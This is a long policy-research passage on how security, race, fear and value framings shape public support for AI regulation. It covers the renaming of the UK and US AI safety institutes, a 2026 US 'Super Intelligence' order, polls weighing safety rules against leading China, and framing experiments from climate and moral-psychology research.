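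Abiri sees a similar pattern in China. President Xi Jinping has called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips. China's final rules on generative AI, issued in 2023, dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement but kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Abiri admits that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial.

### Britain replaces "safety" with "security"

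In English, "safety" usually means protection from harm in general, including accidents, while "security" suggests an attacker. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out that few languages separate the two, and that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both. Governments can also mean different things by the same word. Guo and Zhang found that the term most closely associated with "safety" in official texts on AI was "health" in the European Union, "robustness" in the United States and "stability" in China.

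When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it would explore all the risks, from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Britain and the United States refused to sign a declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* recounts. Three days later Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute.

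The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government also hoped that greater public confidence would lead more businesses to use AI, so it was using a security argument to promote AI as well as to restrain it.

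Kyle insisted that the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. That may be true of its scientists' daily work, but Sunak had promised something different.

The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports the main objections. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said a range of harms might now go unaddressed and warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact said the change downgraded ethics. In Bhatti's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, the Center for Data Innovation made the opposite complaint, that the institute was still too concerned with narrow risks and should have become an "AI Solutions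 Institute" that helped people adopt AI.

Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons technology committee that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes. He also claimed that the new name matched what the public expected of such an institute, though he cited no evidence. On the same day he told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the democratic world had to rally together to maintain its leadership in AI. He justified the new name mainly with the protective argument, but he also used the race argument.

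### America's institute changes its name twice

The American government also dropped "safety" from its AI institute's name, but didn't replace it with "security". On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had for too long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

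Lutnick's plans for CAISI nevertheless relied heavily on security arguments. CAISI would test AI systems for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, which fits the protective argument. It would also assess rivals' progress, resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help America dominate international standards, which fits the race argument. Looking for backdoors in foreign AI systems would fit both arguments.

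People disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from reducing long-term risks towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name. The list of tasks partly supports both views, because the tests continued while the government became more hostile to regulation.

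An organization's name can also change more than its work does. The AI Safety Consortium, a related group of companies and researchers, dropped "safety" from its name in 2026. But its new task groups still cover risks, bias, and chemical and biological security, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

CAISI's later troubles had more to do with power than with its name. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director four days into the job. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of AI models. By November it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.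 Critics fear political interference with the centre's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more attention and money.

### "Super intelligence" as an official term

The third name followed President Trump's order of 29 September 2026, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law permits. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as the start of "the era of super intelligence".

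The order says the new term better captures the technology's promise, potential and rapid progress, and Trump told reporters that "artificial" was a fake word. The order's stated reasons for the term mention no threat, so adopting it is not a securitizing move.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and technology executives signed on the same day, has more to do with security. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), companies promise to monitor their most advanced models, protect against cyber, biological and chemical threats, and pay for independent assessments. They also promise to preserve America's technological advantage. Amodei combined both arguments when he said "we can win safely". But the accord is voluntary, so the companies accepted the language of a grave threat without the compulsory measures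 that such a threat could justify.

The new term will probably confuse people. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that is better than humans at every intellectual task. The order, as quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, applies the term to everything American law already defines as artificial intelligence, including ordinary systems that make predictions or recommendations. Someone who has picked up the official usage might think Sanders's proposal would ban chatbots and spam filters, while a researcher would take it to ban a machine that doesn't exist yet. Pollsters who ask about "superintelligence" will now need to define it. The order also asks Trump's science adviser to propose a legal definition, so the term's official meaning may change again.

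### For and against security language

One argument for security language is that it reaches people who distrust talk of safety. The Center for AI Policy observed that some people had come to think of "AI safety" as including emotional harm, a highly partisan subject in America. The word "security" is less associated with that subject. Anatol Lieven similarly argued in *Climate Change and the Nation State* (2020) that discussing climate change in security language would bring in military officers, the one kind of expert that conservatives widely respect. In the Seismic message test, the message about weapons of mass destruction did best with Trump voters, which fits this idea, though the test measured only which messages people found compelling.

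Security language also gives officials something definite to do. A civil servant who hears that "AI could harm society" may not know whom to call, but "criminals could use AI to attack a hospital" involves a culprit, a target and several government departments. Britain's institute works with the Ministry of Defence and the National Cyber Security Centre, and according to Transformer it has more influence across government than its American counterpart. Its name can't account for all of that influence, because its budget is also six to eight times as large, based on figures from Transformer and the Associated Press.

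Critics reply that looking for attackers narrows the range of harms governments consider. The Center for AI Policy compared a focus on misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether it is safe. An AI system that fails while running an electricity grid could be disastrous even if nobody meant any harm. Kyle partly answered this objection in his letter by saying that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* that safety and security "go hand in hand" and that the work matters more than the title. Neither reply addresses concerns about bias, which the British government deliberately left out.

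Another worry is that security language encourages secrecy and hasty approval. Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear AI for military use before it was ready. She wanted evaluations independent of the industry. The two institutes' records don't support the worry about secrecy. The UK AI Security Institute keeps finding weaknesses that AI companies list in their public reports, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had to stop publishing. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that a government's goals for its testing institute matter more than the institute's name.

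The objection about rivalry is more serious for the race argument than for the protective one. If American leaders say they must dominate AI, Chinese leaders have a reason to hurry, and their hurry then seems to confirm what the Americans said. China's ambassador told the United Nations Security Council in 2023 that "a certain developed country" was seeking technological hegemony and obstructing others. The protective argument doesn't depend on a foreign enemy, since terrorists and runaway AI systems threaten both countries. But a speaker who illustrates it with Chinese hackers may unintentionally strengthen the belief in a race. Daniel Deudney made a related objection in 1990, when he argued that linking the environment to national security would stir up nationalism, which is a poor basis for solving a problem that countries share.

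### Security frames for climate change

Climate campaigners tried security language years before AI campaigners did, also hoping to win over conservatives. Myers, Nisbet and colleagues (2012), in *A public health frame arouses hopeful emotions about climate change*, tested security language on 1,127 Americans in December 2010. They sorted people into six groups, from the most alarmed about climate change to the most dismissive. Within each group, they randomly assigned people to read an article about climate change's risks to the environment, public health or national security. Each article also described the benefits of acting.

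The health article was the most likely to produce emotions that fit with support for climate action, such as hope. The national security article seemed to anger some of the people it was supposed to win over, those who already doubted or dismissed climate change. Perhaps they felt that somebody was using the army's good name to promote a cause they had already rejected.

Myers and colleagues say only that the security frame may have backfired, and their caution is justified. Six groups and three articles make 18 combinations, averaging about 63 people each, so a few angry readers could noticeably change the results. They also measured emotions, not votes or support for a law.

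Later experiments have given mixed results. *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy* (Singh and Swanson, 2017) compared national security, human rights and environmental frames. It found no overall effect on how important people thought climate policy was, but some evidence that frames could make Republicans consider it less important. *Climate change as a polarizing cue* (Feldman and Hart, 2018) found that Republicans supported low-carbon energy policies less when a text justified them by climate change than when it gave other reasons, such as air pollution or energy security.

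These results are compatible, because the experiments used security language for different purposes. Myers and colleagues asked doubters to accept that climate change was a threat to the nation. But someone who wants secure energy supplies can support wind farms without believing in climate change. Supporters of an AI rule could likewise justify it by a danger that sceptics already believe in, such as foreign hackers, without asking them to accept that AI could escape human control. This might win support for the rule without changing sceptics' view of AI.

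## Security arguments about AI: what moves the public and what does not

Researchers have run few comparable experiments on AI. In an early one, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT's release. The experiment, reported in Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), tested whether a short article about an AI arms race with China could change what people wanted the American government to do.

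### The arms race experiment

All the participants first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning. The United States and China were spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, propaganda and other uses. The researchers then randomly divided people into four groups:

- 510 people read nothing more.
- 505 read a nationalist article. Military and technology leaders called for much more spending to stay ahead of China, and a leaked memo compared China's programme to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.
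- 493 read a warning about the arms race. The two countries might rush to deploy military systems that they could not fully understand or control, and the result could be a rapid escalation involving nuclear weapons. The article ended with Elon Musk's view that competition over AI was the likeliest cause of a third world war.
- 492 read the same warning with a different ending, which the researchers called "common humanity". Stephen Hawking said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, but also that researchers could create AI for the good of the world.

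Everyone then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages".

Only the arms race warning had a clear effect, and only on support for military investment. Among people who read the warning, 46% agreed with such investment and 20% disagreed, compared with 49% and 14% among those who read no article. Zhang and Dafoe report that the warning reduced agreement by 27%, but this does not mean that more than a quarter of supporters changed their minds.

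The 27% compares average scores. According to the response tables, the average was about 0.614 without an article and 0.446 after the warning, so the fall was

(0.614 − 0.446) ÷ 0.614 ≈ 27%

This percentage depends on how the answers are numbered. If the researchers had numbered the same five answers from 1 to 5, the averages would have been 3.614 and 3.446, a fall of less than 5%. The absolute change is more informative. The warning lowered support by 0.17 points on a scale that spans four points, or about 0.15 standard deviations, which is similar to the gap between the hopeful and frightening sentences that Bingaman and colleagues tested.

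The effect could also be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.30 points, which excludes zero. But testing three articles on two statements gives six comparisons, and if none of the articles had any effect, at least one result this strong would appear about 9% of the time.

The nationalist article did not raise support for military investment. Average support was slightly lower than without an article, by 0.08 points, and the data make a rise of more than about 0.06 points unlikely. However, everyone in the experiment had already read that China was spending billions on AI weapons, and the statement they rated also mentioned falling behind China. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of hearing more of a race argument that participants had already heard.

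The warning had an effect when it ended with Musk but almost none when it ended with Hawking, although the rest of the text was the same. Hawking's hopeful remark may have cancelled out the fear, much as hope seemed to reduce support for a pause in Roniger's experiment. People may also have reacted differently to the two men, and chance could account for much of the gap.

### Why people wanted both weapons and cooperation

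Although the two statements look like opposites, whether someone wanted more military AI was almost no help in predicting whether they wanted to cooperate with China. The correlation between the answers was −0.05. It would have been close to −1 if people who agreed with one statement had consistently rejected the other.

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the Center for the Governance of AI's online version of the chapter on this experiment, attributes the result to many people not considering the two policies mutually exclusive. Their position is reasonable, since the United States built missiles during the Cold War while negotiating treaties to limit them, and some officials thought the missiles helped the negotiations.

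The way people answer surveys may also have pushed the correlation towards zero. Some agree with whatever statement they read, which makes answers to opposing statements look more compatible. Others have no real opinion and answer almost at random. About 13% said they didn't know, and the researchers' standard procedure gave them the average score, which also weakens any correlation.

Zhang and Dafoe conclude that anyone who wants to warn the public about an arms race must explain the trade-off between building AI weapons and cooperating with China. People who think America can do both may not turn against the weapons when they are warned about the race. The researchers suggest testing longer articles or videos that explain how military investment could make cooperation less likely.

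They also say that people who read the arms race warning were more likely to see the two policies as incompatible, but the evidence is weak. The correlations in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* are −0.12 for that group and −0.06 for people who read no article. With about 500 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### The missing comparison between security and fear

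Campaigners would most like to know whether a security message wins more support for AI rules than a frightening message about the same danger. A limited search found no experiment that randomly assigned people to one or the other to compare the effects, so claims that security arguments work better than fear are still guesses. Zhang and Dafoe's arms race warning doesn't answer the question, because it was both frightening and about security, and they asked about military spending and cooperation with China, not safety rules.

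The indirect evidence is mixed. Messages about weapons did better than messages about extinction in the Seismic ranking. But when the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about separate proposals in June 2026, federal national-security testing had less support (59%, with 23% opposed) than mandatory safety testing before release (71%, with 13% opposed). This suggests that adding "national security" to a policy won't automatically make it popular. It doesn't show that the word "security" put people off, because the proposals differed in other ways too.

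In the same poll, more Republicans supported mandatory safety testing (72%) than national-security testing (65%). Support for national-security testing was lower among Democrats, at 56%, so a campaigner who only compared the parties might mistakenly choose the security version for a Republican audience.

Some experimental evidence from China suggests that rivalry can make people accept less protection. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* describes an experiment in which researchers reminded a randomly chosen group of Chinese internet users of the technological conflict with the United States, including competition in AI. The reminders made people more willing to share their data. Privacy is not the same as AI safety, and Chinese and American audiences may react differently, but the experiment is a reason not to dismiss the race argument just because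 one American article failed in 2018.

A direct test would give every group a message about the same danger and the same remedy. One version could describe the attack vividly, another could calmly identify a hostile state as the attacker, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Everyone would answer the same questions about testing AI systems before release. The version that does both is needed because naming an enemy may make a message more persuasive only when people are frightened, or only when they aren't.

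An experiment comparing the fear and security messages would have to be large. Suppose 70% of people support testing after the fear message and 73% after the security message. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, researchers would need roughly 3,500 people per message, about seven times as many as Zhang and Dafoe had. With groups of 500, they would usually find no significant difference.

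### Polls that make people choose

Pollsters have asked more often whether Americans would accept slower progress, or even a Chinese lead, in return for safety rules. The AI Policy Institute commissioned one such poll in 2024, and TIME published the results. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that promotes American competitiveness in technology. Change Research asked about the trade-off in two separate years.

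| Source | Date and sample | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | Late June 2024, 1,040 Americans | "Taking a careful controlled approach" by blocking tools that terrorists and adversaries could use, or "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to be first | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose caution |
| Change Research | 23–28 March 2025, 2,299 registered voters | Whether to have stricter rules at home even if they make American companies less competitive globally | A majority chose stricter rules |
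| Vigers and Lall | 2025, American adults | "Maintain rules for AI safety and data security" even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it "as quickly as possible" with fewer rules | 80% chose rules, 9% chose speed |
| Change Research | 3–7 April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Whether to have stricter rules even if America might lose its lead to China | A majority chose stricter rules |

Americans chose caution every time, but most also want their country to lead in AI. In the survey that Vigers and Lall describe, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted the rules. If everyone answered both questions, at least 59% wanted both (79% + 80% − 100%). Most voters in Change Research's 2025 survey also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress.

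A survey of 2,000 adults by the think tank RAND in March and April 2025 also found support for both American leadership in AI and oversight of the technology. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) reports that 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% rated it 10. People were just as worried about China becoming the leader. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78% of respondents to the same survey gave a 6 or more to the importance of having a responsible body monitor the most capable AI systems.

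RAND's survey didn't require respondents to rank winning the AI race against anything else, so it doesn't quite support RAND's conclusion that Americans seem to agree that winning should be a top national priority.

### How people can value the lead and still choose the rules

Suppose someone would choose safety rules whenever

S > p × L

where S is how much they value the safety that the rules would bring, L is how much they value America's lead, and p is the chance they see that the rules would cost America that lead. Someone who values the lead twice as much as the safety should still choose the rules if they think p is less than a half.

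The polls present rules as slowing AI down or possibly letting China take the lead, but respondents may not believe this. Some who choose the rules may be willing to fall behind China, while others may doubt that testing AI systems would make America fall behind. The polls can't distinguish between these groups, but a convincing story about a rule that let a Chinese company overtake an American one would probably change only the second group's answers.

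The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives the second person some support. It points out that no country has had more extensive AI regulation than China over the past four years, and that China largely caught up with the United States during that time. This counts against the claim that regulation guarantees defeat, but it doesn't prove that regulation is harmless, since China might have caught up sooner without it.

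Many Americans also don't think the United States leads in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, 36% said China was more advanced in AI and 12% said the United States was. A question about giving up America's lead makes little sense to someone who believes China is ahead. For that person, the race argument would have to be about catching up, which could sound more urgent or more hopeless.

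People who worry about China may want something other than weaker rules. Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. "None of the above" was the most popular answer, but people who named a type of organization most often chose multinational or public-private partnerships. People more concerned about Chinese leadership were more likely to choose the American government or private firms. Each extra point of concern, on a scale up to 10, went with about 14% higher odds of choosing the government rather than "none of the above". Concern about Chinese leadership had no measurable link with saying that no oversight was necessary.

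These results suggest that fear of China may affect who Americans want in charge of AI more than whether they want anyone in charge. But the results are correlations. Also, probably few people rejected oversight altogether, so a weak link between fear of China and support for oversight would be hard to detect.

### How wording and sponsors affect the figures

Pew Research Center found that 43% of Americans consider it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, and another 34% consider it somewhat important. The combined 77% is close to the 79% in the survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project. Most of the apparent disagreement between 43% and 79% therefore comes from which answers are counted as "important". Campaigners for faster development can accurately quote the higher figure, and their opponents can accurately quote the lower one.

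The top score on RAND's scale for American leadership, 10, was labeled "critical to U.S. national interest". That wording may have encouraged patriotic people to choose 10, although nobody has tested this by randomly changing the label.

The AI Policy Institute's 2024 question in effect compared two security arguments, rather than safety with security. The purpose of the careful option was to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which is the protective security argument. The purpose of the fast option was to be the first country with extremely powerful AI, which is the race argument. The result suggests that Americans prefer protection to racing when they see the two side by side. It doesn't show how many would choose the careful option if its purpose were to reduce bias or prevent accidents.

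In another question from the same poll, 50% said America should use its advantage to enforce safety restrictions and testing that would stop any country from building a powerful AI system. Only 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. Support for the cautious option was well below the 75% it got in the other question, perhaps because this version involved America restraining the whole world.

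The alternative offered in a poll question can change the result as much as the policy itself. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they would ban data centres in their area. An identically worded ban won 57% support when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but 38% when the alternative was data centres with safeguards.

This helps to interpret the institute's most striking result, that 78% preferred mandatory safety standards and only 8% preferred no regulation. The standards would prevent AI from being used to create bioweapons or evading human control, while the other option put all the responsibility for illegal activity on users, which hardly anyone would choose. The choice between required and voluntary government reviews of the most capable models was closer, with 65% preferring required reviews and 22% preferring voluntary ones. None of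 the forced choices in the institute's 2026 report was directly between safety standards and staying ahead of China.

Sponsors can affect all of these decisions. The AI Policy Institute advocates a more cautious path in AI development. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations whose members could lose work to AI, commissioned a poll that Jones (2026) reported in March in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*. The poll found that more people supported safeguards than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because someone can easily agree with both.

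Sponsorship can't explain the whole pattern, though. A sponsor's politics is a reason to read a survey question carefully, but the question itself matters more. The most one-sided answer to a direct trade-off, 80% to 9%, came from a survey by an organization that wants America to be more competitive. That question never mentioned China, and it asked about "maintaining" rules, which makes them sound like something America already has and would be reckless to give up.

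### Differences by party and age

Republicans care much more about leading in AI, but they are only slightly less supportive of safety rules.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| American leadership in AI is extremely or very important (Pew Research Center, June 2026) | 34% | 54% |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (Vigers and Lall, 2025) | 88% | 79% |
| Choose mandatory standards over no regulation (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 82% | 77% |
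| Support controls on AI exports to adversaries (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 61% | 72% |

The 20-point gap in the first row comes with only small gaps in the second and third. This suggests that caring about the lead does little to make people oppose rules, though it may explain some of the small gaps. Change Research also found more opposition to regulation among Republicans in April 2026, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even when the question mentioned losing the lead to China.

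Export controls hold China back, so they appeal to people who see AI as a contest. A politician who wants Republican votes for AI regulation would probably find it easier to win them with export controls than with most other measures. But export controls do nothing to make American systems safer, so support for them shouldn't count as support for safety testing.

Age differences are the clearest evidence that support for American leadership in AI and caution about the technology can go together. Pew Research Center found that 56% of people aged 65 and over considered American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. Older people are also the most cautious. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Only half of voters under 35 preferred required government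 reviews to voluntary ones, compared with 65% of all voters.

Older Americans are therefore a promising audience for both security arguments. This may be because they have read more news about threats of all kinds, or because they trust the government more to deal with those threats. Either way, a campaign that persuades them to support the AI race will also reach the people most worried about the technology.

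### The seven-country experiment

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment that tried to find out whether people outside the United States make the same choice as Americans. It also tried to separate the appeal of a rule from the appeal of whoever makes it, which a single question can't do. In December 2025 the researchers surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

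They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. Everyone compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal had three features:

- Its aim was either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation in AI.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it.
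- It would apply at either the national or the international level.

Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one added to a proposal's chance of being chosen. Aiming at safety instead of innovation added 12.5 percentage points. Giving authority to government instead of technology firms added 2.9 points, as did making the rules international instead of national. By these estimates, people would choose a proposal with all three popular features about 59% of the time, and one with none of them about 41% of the time. The researchers say that the least popular combination, national rules written by companies to promote innovation, resembles the current American approach.

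In the United States, 43.5% of respondents failed a demanding attention check. In all seven countries, preferences among those who passed were the same or slightly stronger, so careless answers probably made the effects look smaller than they are.

The results for warfare are the most relevant to the race argument because they bear on whether the prospect of a stronger army makes people less cautious. Before choosing, people read about the benefits of military AI, including battlefield advantages, as well as its risks. The preference for safety was 13.7 points for warfare, compared with 12.1 for the workplace and 11.8 for policing. These figures are too close to rank, but there is no sign that people care less about safety when the subject is war.

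Still, the experiment didn't test the race argument. "Technological innovation" is a much milder goal than beating China, and some people might be willing to give up innovation for safety but not a military lead. The experiment also measured which rules people prefer, not whether a message can change their preferences.

The preference for international rules was clearest for military AI, where one country's decisions most obviously endanger others. But it came mostly from respondents outside the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones, even when the subject was warfare. An agreement on military AI would therefore be popular in many countries whose consent matters less, but the American and Chinese governments would feel little public pressure to sign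 one.

"International" is also ambiguous, because the proposals didn't say whether a rival would take part. In the survey that Vigers and Lall describe, 42% of Americans wanted to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a few close allies, and 14% alone. Someone could want rules with Britain and Japan while strongly opposing a treaty with China. Zhang and Dafoe did ask about cooperating with China, and Americans on average weakly agreed, but that was in 2018.

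Left-right ideology made no real difference to which rules people preferred in the seven countries, which fits the small gaps between American parties. Social position made more difference. The preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 percentage points weaker among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. If officials and executives think like other people with similar jobs and incomes, the race argument could persuade the people who make AI policy more than it persuades the public. According to securitization theory, persuading a small audience like that can be enough for an issue to be treated as a matter of security.

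## Appeals to values: children, dignity, fairness and human control

Advocates who don't want to talk about enemies can appeal to values instead. In 2025 and 2026, churches, unions and politicians made many value arguments for and against AI regulation, but researchers have tested very few of them.

### Value arguments in use

Religious leaders often talk about dignity. In May 2025, two days after his election, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that AI posed "new challenges for the defence of human dignity, justice and labour". He had chosen his name partly to honour Leo XIII, who wrote about the rights of workers during the industrial revolution. The Catholic Church's theme for its 2026 World Day of Social Communications was "Preserving Human Voices and Faces".

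Two American evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to President Trump in May 2025. They wanted rapid development of AI tools that could cure diseases, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

Politicians who make arguments about families mostly talk about chatbots. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a ban on AI companions for minors. Hawley said that chatbots use "fake empathy" to form relationships with children.

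Supporters and opponents of AI regulation both appeal to work and freedom. The AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of unions, wants workers to have a say in how employers use AI. Vice President JD Vance promised a "pro-worker growth path" for AI in a Paris speech in which he attacked heavy regulation. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 treats the use of computers as a freedom that the state may restrict only for very strong reasons. In the same year, a public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called for a ban on superintelligence, citing "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control" among other reasons.

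Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of any of these statements. Many people make such arguments, which shows only that they expect them to work.

### Moral reframing

Moral reframing means arguing for a policy from values the audience already holds instead of the speaker's own. It draws on moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed. According to the theory, people judge right and wrong by several separate concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals rely mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh all five more equally. If this is right, an environmentalist who talks only about harm leaves out reasons that matter to conservatives.

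Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested this idea in *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013). They randomly gave 308 Americans one of three articles. The first described the harm that people do to nature, with pictures of tree stumps and a barren coral reef. The second described how pollution contaminates the land and people's bodies, with pictures of filthy drinking water and a forest full of garbage. The third was about the history of neckties. Among those who read about harm, liberals supported environmental protection more than conservatives did, but the gap largely disappeared among those who read about contamination. The contamination article made conservatives feel more disgust, which seemed to explain the change.

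In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and only 9% appealed to conservative values. When they asked conservatives to persuade liberals that English should be America's official language, 8% appealed to liberal values.

They then ran four experiments that compared a usual argument with a reframed one.

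| Policy | Audience to persuade | Usual argument | Reframed argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal health care | Conservatives | Fairness | Purity: uninsured people spread disease |
| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Fairness | Loyalty: gay couples are proud, patriotic Americans |
| Military spending | Liberals | Loyalty and authority | Fairness: the military gives poor people and minorities a chance to advance |
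| English as the official language | Liberals | Loyalty | Fairness: immigrants would face less discrimination |

In each case the target audience supported the policy more after the reframed argument.

These effects are probably smaller than they look. If half of the 308 people in the 2013 experiment were conservative, only about 50 conservatives read each article. In a simple comparison of two groups of 50, the measured difference must be at least about 0.4 standard deviations to be statistically significant, which is larger than the average effect of a fear appeal (0.29). Significant effects in small experiments tend to be overestimates, because smaller ones would not have counted as significant.

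Larger tests have supported the basic idea. Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer's *Resolving the progressive paradox* (2023) reports two experiments, with 4,138 people in total, about an imaginary presidential candidate with left-wing economic policies. Conservatives supported him more when he justified the policies by patriotism, family and respect for tradition than when he talked about equality and social justice. Moderates did too, which the researchers hadn't expected. But Willer was involved in both lines of research, so this is not an independent replication. The main result was also about support for the candidate rather than for his policies.

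### When reframing does little

The best-known negative result is Bernauer and McGrath's *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016). In two experiments with 1,675 people in total, they compared the standard justification for cutting emissions, reducing the risks of climate change, with three others: new technology and green jobs, stronger communities, and better health. None of the three reliably won more support than the standard one. They concluded that reducing climate risks should remain the main justification.

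This result doesn't refute Feinberg and Willer, because Bernauer and McGrath tested extra benefits that appeal to most people, namely jobs and health, and didn't match a moral argument to a particular audience's morality. It does count against the looser claim, which campaigners often make, that a more attractive reason for a policy will make it more popular. People may already know that clean air is good for them and have taken that into account.

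Moral reframing may also be less useful for AI than for climate change, because it is meant to reach people whose politics put them off a policy, and American opinion on AI rules is still not very partisan. Even if reframing closed the whole gap between the parties in the AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll, it would add only five points to Republican support for mandatory standards. It would be more useful if the parties moved apart, or for making people who already agree care more, though experiments on reframing have mostly not measured that second effect.

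The closest evidence on AI comes from Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues' *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* (2022). Across three experiments, 4,756 Americans read moral arguments, non-moral arguments or no arguments against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Both kinds of argument persuaded people, but the moral ones also made them less willing to compromise and led them to see the issue in more moral terms. The non-moral arguments led them to see it in less moral terms.

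Supporters who see any concession as a betrayal make it harder for a campaign to negotiate a law. A bill on AI testing, for example, has to settle which systems to cover, how long tests may last and what happens to companies that fail. However, the experiments didn't compare conservative and liberal versions of an argument for AI safety rules, and no published experiment seems to have done so.

### Articles about AI's benefits and risks

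Other experiments have tested appeals to many values at once by describing AI's possible benefits or harms to people. In May 2024, a team at Georgia State University gave some Americans a mock news article called "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", which described how AI would bring better diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets and personal tutoring. Others read an article of similar length about the risks of AI in the same areas, including the risk that students might never learn to write. A control group read only a definition of AI. The analysis included 829 people who read about benefits, 877 who read about risks and 1,330 in the control group.

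In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read an optimistic text about AI and energy, a pessimistic one, or nothing. The optimistic group read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% in combination with energy policies and cleaner power. The pessimistic group read that AI could consume as much electricity as a whole country, with a comparison between the electricity needed to put AI into every Google search and Ireland's annual consumption.

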